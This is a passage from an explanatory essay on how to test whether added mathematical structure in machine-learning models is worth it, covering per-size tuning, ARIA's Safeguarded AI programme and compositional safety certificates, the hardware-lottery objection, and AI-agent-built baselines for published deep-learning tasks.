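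As the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) rose from 1.9 million to 15 million, the untuned gap shrank from 0.035 to 0.024, while the tuned gap grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The share of the advantage that remained after tuning therefore doubled, from 10% to 21%. These figures come from a simpler tuning method that Xin had enough compute to run at every size. Wen and colleagues had found the opposite trend for other optimizers, so the direction is hard to predict. Xin's trend is also uncertain, because the larger sizes were run with one seed each and some of the best settings lay outside the range tried.

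Each model size needs its own tuning. When Xin predicted the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones, the prediction error worsened the result by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a large fraction of the gap in question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that good settings are rarer for small models than for large ones, so the small comparisons that most researchers can run need the most careful tuning.

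Xin had also written down three predictions for the ratio between the two versions' best settings, all of them 1 or more. Under one learning-rate schedule the measured ratio was 0.29, which Xin reports as unexplained. Without the written predictions, a researcher could easily have invented an explanation and presented it as the original idea.

### Benefits other than accuracy

Some structures are meant to provide a proof, a safety guarantee or a part that people can read. The procedure still applies, but the team has to measure that benefit instead of accuracy. For a readable part, the team checks whether changing it alters the model's behaviour in the way its label suggests, and whether people who use it find more deliberately planted faults than people with simpler tools do.

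A guarantee needs different checks. A proof is about a mathematical model of a system, so researchers have to check that the model fits the real system and that the proved property rules out the harm people care about. They should also ask whether ordinary methods could have given the same assurance with less work.

For example, category theory, a very general mathematics of how things combine, is central to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, quotes the programme's original aim of giving AI "quantitative safety guarantees" like those people already expect of nuclear power stations and airliners. The programme has since shifted towards tools that help AI agents model systems mathematically and prove things about them.

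In Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director explains the role of category theory: "Our bet on what makes this achievable is categorical and diagrammatic foundations." Electronic circuits, syntax trees and many other models are diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single language should be able to represent and combine them. Baez (2025), a category theorist who chose not to join the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that, as he understands the idea, software built on abstract mathematics is "more flexible, yet also easier to formally verify". Matteo Capucci, who did join, commented under Baez's post that "the innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once".

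*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), a paper from the programme, gives a rule for combining safety certificates. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a pump keeps its pressure below 5 bar as long as its inflow stays below 10 litres a second, and a pipe is safe as long as the pressure entering it stays below 6 bar. The pump's guarantee implies the pipe's assumption, so the two are safe together whenever the inflow stays below 10 litres a second. The same rule covers machines that move in discrete steps, random processes and systems described by differential equations.

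The proof establishes that the rule is valid, but it can't show that engineers will verify more systems with it. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. Reasoning from assumptions to guarantees is an established method, so their contribution is a single rule that covers many kinds of system. A test should measure whether this generality saves work.

Formal verification has already had successes without the categorical toolkit. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system. The toolkit therefore has to make proofs require less effort, or make them possible for systems that existing tools can't handle.

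A fair test would give two teams the same system to verify, one with the categorical toolkit and the other with the best existing tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) names a verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration, and a firewall would suit this test. Both teams would need the same AI models. ARIA changed its plans because general AI models were improving faster than it had expected, so a success in 2027 might come more from the models than from the category theory. The test should count expert hours as well as proved properties. It should also include a late change to one component, because a rule for combining certificates should help most when a team can reuse old proofs.

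The testers should also plant mistakes in the specifications and count how many each team catches. Ammann points out that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust in the results comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check.

The programme seems open to this kind of comparison, since Ammann expects users to be able to compare its verified systems with existing baselines. The theory work alone won't provide such a comparison, so the programme still seems to be a bet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the theory work's intended output as a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that most of the category-theory teams had by then left the main project, and that those remaining were to write about 300 pages by September 2026.

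### Young ideas and old rivals

The main objection to such testing is that it favours whatever is already popular. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. For example, researchers had most of the main components of neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became popular only when graphics processors made them fast enough. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes a similar point about tuning. Once a class of models becomes popular, people adapt it to more tasks and find better settings for it, and the improved results then look like evidence that the original idea was better.

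The objection is right about comparisons with established rivals. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, for instance, looked much better once someone found a fast way to compute their curves. But the objection applies much less to the retrained controls. A flat copy of a new curved detector is just as new and uses the same code, and the team can tune both equally. If the curvature adds nothing in that comparison, a rival's long history can't be the reason. The flat copy of HyboNet showed that this control isn't perfect, so a well-made plain model is worth including too.

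Hardware can affect even this comparison if the structure needs operations that current chips run slowly. The team should then report accuracy at equal numbers of operations as well as at equal running time. If the model has an advantage only at equal numbers of operations, the team has a reason to write faster code but not yet a reason to use the model.

A paper that reports a better detector today needs a fair comparison today, even if its underlying idea is young. Supporters of any failed idea can say that it came too early, and histories mostly cover the ideas that later succeeded. Supporters of a young idea can make their case testable by naming the missing condition, such as a larger model or a faster implementation, and predicting how much the idea's advantage over the trivial version will grow once that condition is met.

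### "Not yet shown" and "shown useless"

Ten runs were enough to reject the invented claim. With three runs and the same spread, the interval would have been about −0.8 to 1.6, which includes both a small loss and a gain well above the margin, so the right verdict would have been "not yet shown". The same verdict applies if nobody has retrained a suitable control, no matter how many seeds were run.

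Showing that a structure is useless takes much more evidence, and the finding applies only to a particular task, margin and range of scales. Hyperbolic networks, for example, add nothing on some tasks and help on others. A team can drop an idea long before anyone has shown it to be useless, because the team has something better to try.

A team doesn't always need all eight steps. If an idea beats a good simple rival on clean data, takes little compute to run and nobody makes a safety claim for it, the team can use it without knowing why it works. The first three steps often take only a few days and seem worth doing for almost any idea. The retrained controls and larger scales are worth the money when the structure makes the system slower or more complicated, and above all when someone plans to trust the system because of its mathematics. These tests can also need less hardware than people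 expect. Xin did all 81 training runs on a single modest graphics processor, although each of the largest took about 23 hours.

### Baselines built by AI agents

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that presented deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, to build a baseline for each task. The agent had the training data and the test inputs, but no test answers, internet access, graphics processor or pretrained weights. It could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes. They repeated this five times per task.

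They measured the strength of a baseline as

(B − T) / (D − T),

where B is the baseline's score, D is the published score of the deep-learning method, and T is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average. If guessing gives 0.50, the published method 0.80 and the baseline 0.77, the strength is 0.27/0.30, or 90%.

The median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. The agent failed to produce usable predictions in 23 of 180 attempts, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

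On nine tasks, five hours of repeated attempts raised the mean strength from 0.88 to 0.96, but with so few tasks the difference wasn't significant. Running the agent five times and keeping the attempt with the best score on held-out training data takes less compute. In the main experiment, this gave a mean of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the typical attempt.

These baselines are only loosely "simple." The prompt asked for a "reasonable" model, and 47 of the 157 scored scripts used PyTorch, a neural network library. A baseline that matches the published score therefore shows that the published design wasn't necessary to reach it, but doesn't always show that a simple model is enough.

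The comparison also has several weaknesses:

- Ellington and colleagues used the published scores and did not rerun the original models. For 13 tasks, they compared a score on one split of the data with a single published figure for a study that had used several splits.
- The task notes stated the published score for at least 23 tasks. The agent often knew its target, though an audit found no sign that its scripts in the main experiment used it.
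- The model may have seen some of the papers or datasets in its own training.
- The tasks come only from studies with public data, so 12 out of 36 is not an estimate for the whole literature.

The same percentage shortfall can also mean different drops in score. On one task, the published method scored 0.66 where guessing gives 0.50, so a shortfall of 10% of its margin over guessing is 0.016. On another, it scored 0.95 against the same guessing score, so the same shortfall is 0.045. For a safety monitor, the last few percent may include the cases that matter.

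The task description can greatly affect the strength of an agent's baseline. One task was to predict finger forces from recordings of nerve signals to the muscles. The agent's baseline had a strength of 1.01 when the notes included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. In another experiment without those notes, the strength was 0.15. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that the task needs deep learning.

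A strong baseline from an agent is therefore more informative than a weak one. On six tasks, the typical baseline recovered less than half of the published gain. All six gave the agent raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates, but the agent did well on several other tasks with similar inputs. The six tasks may need the published designs, or the agent may have built weak baselines. To find out, a researcher would have to try building a better baseline by hand.
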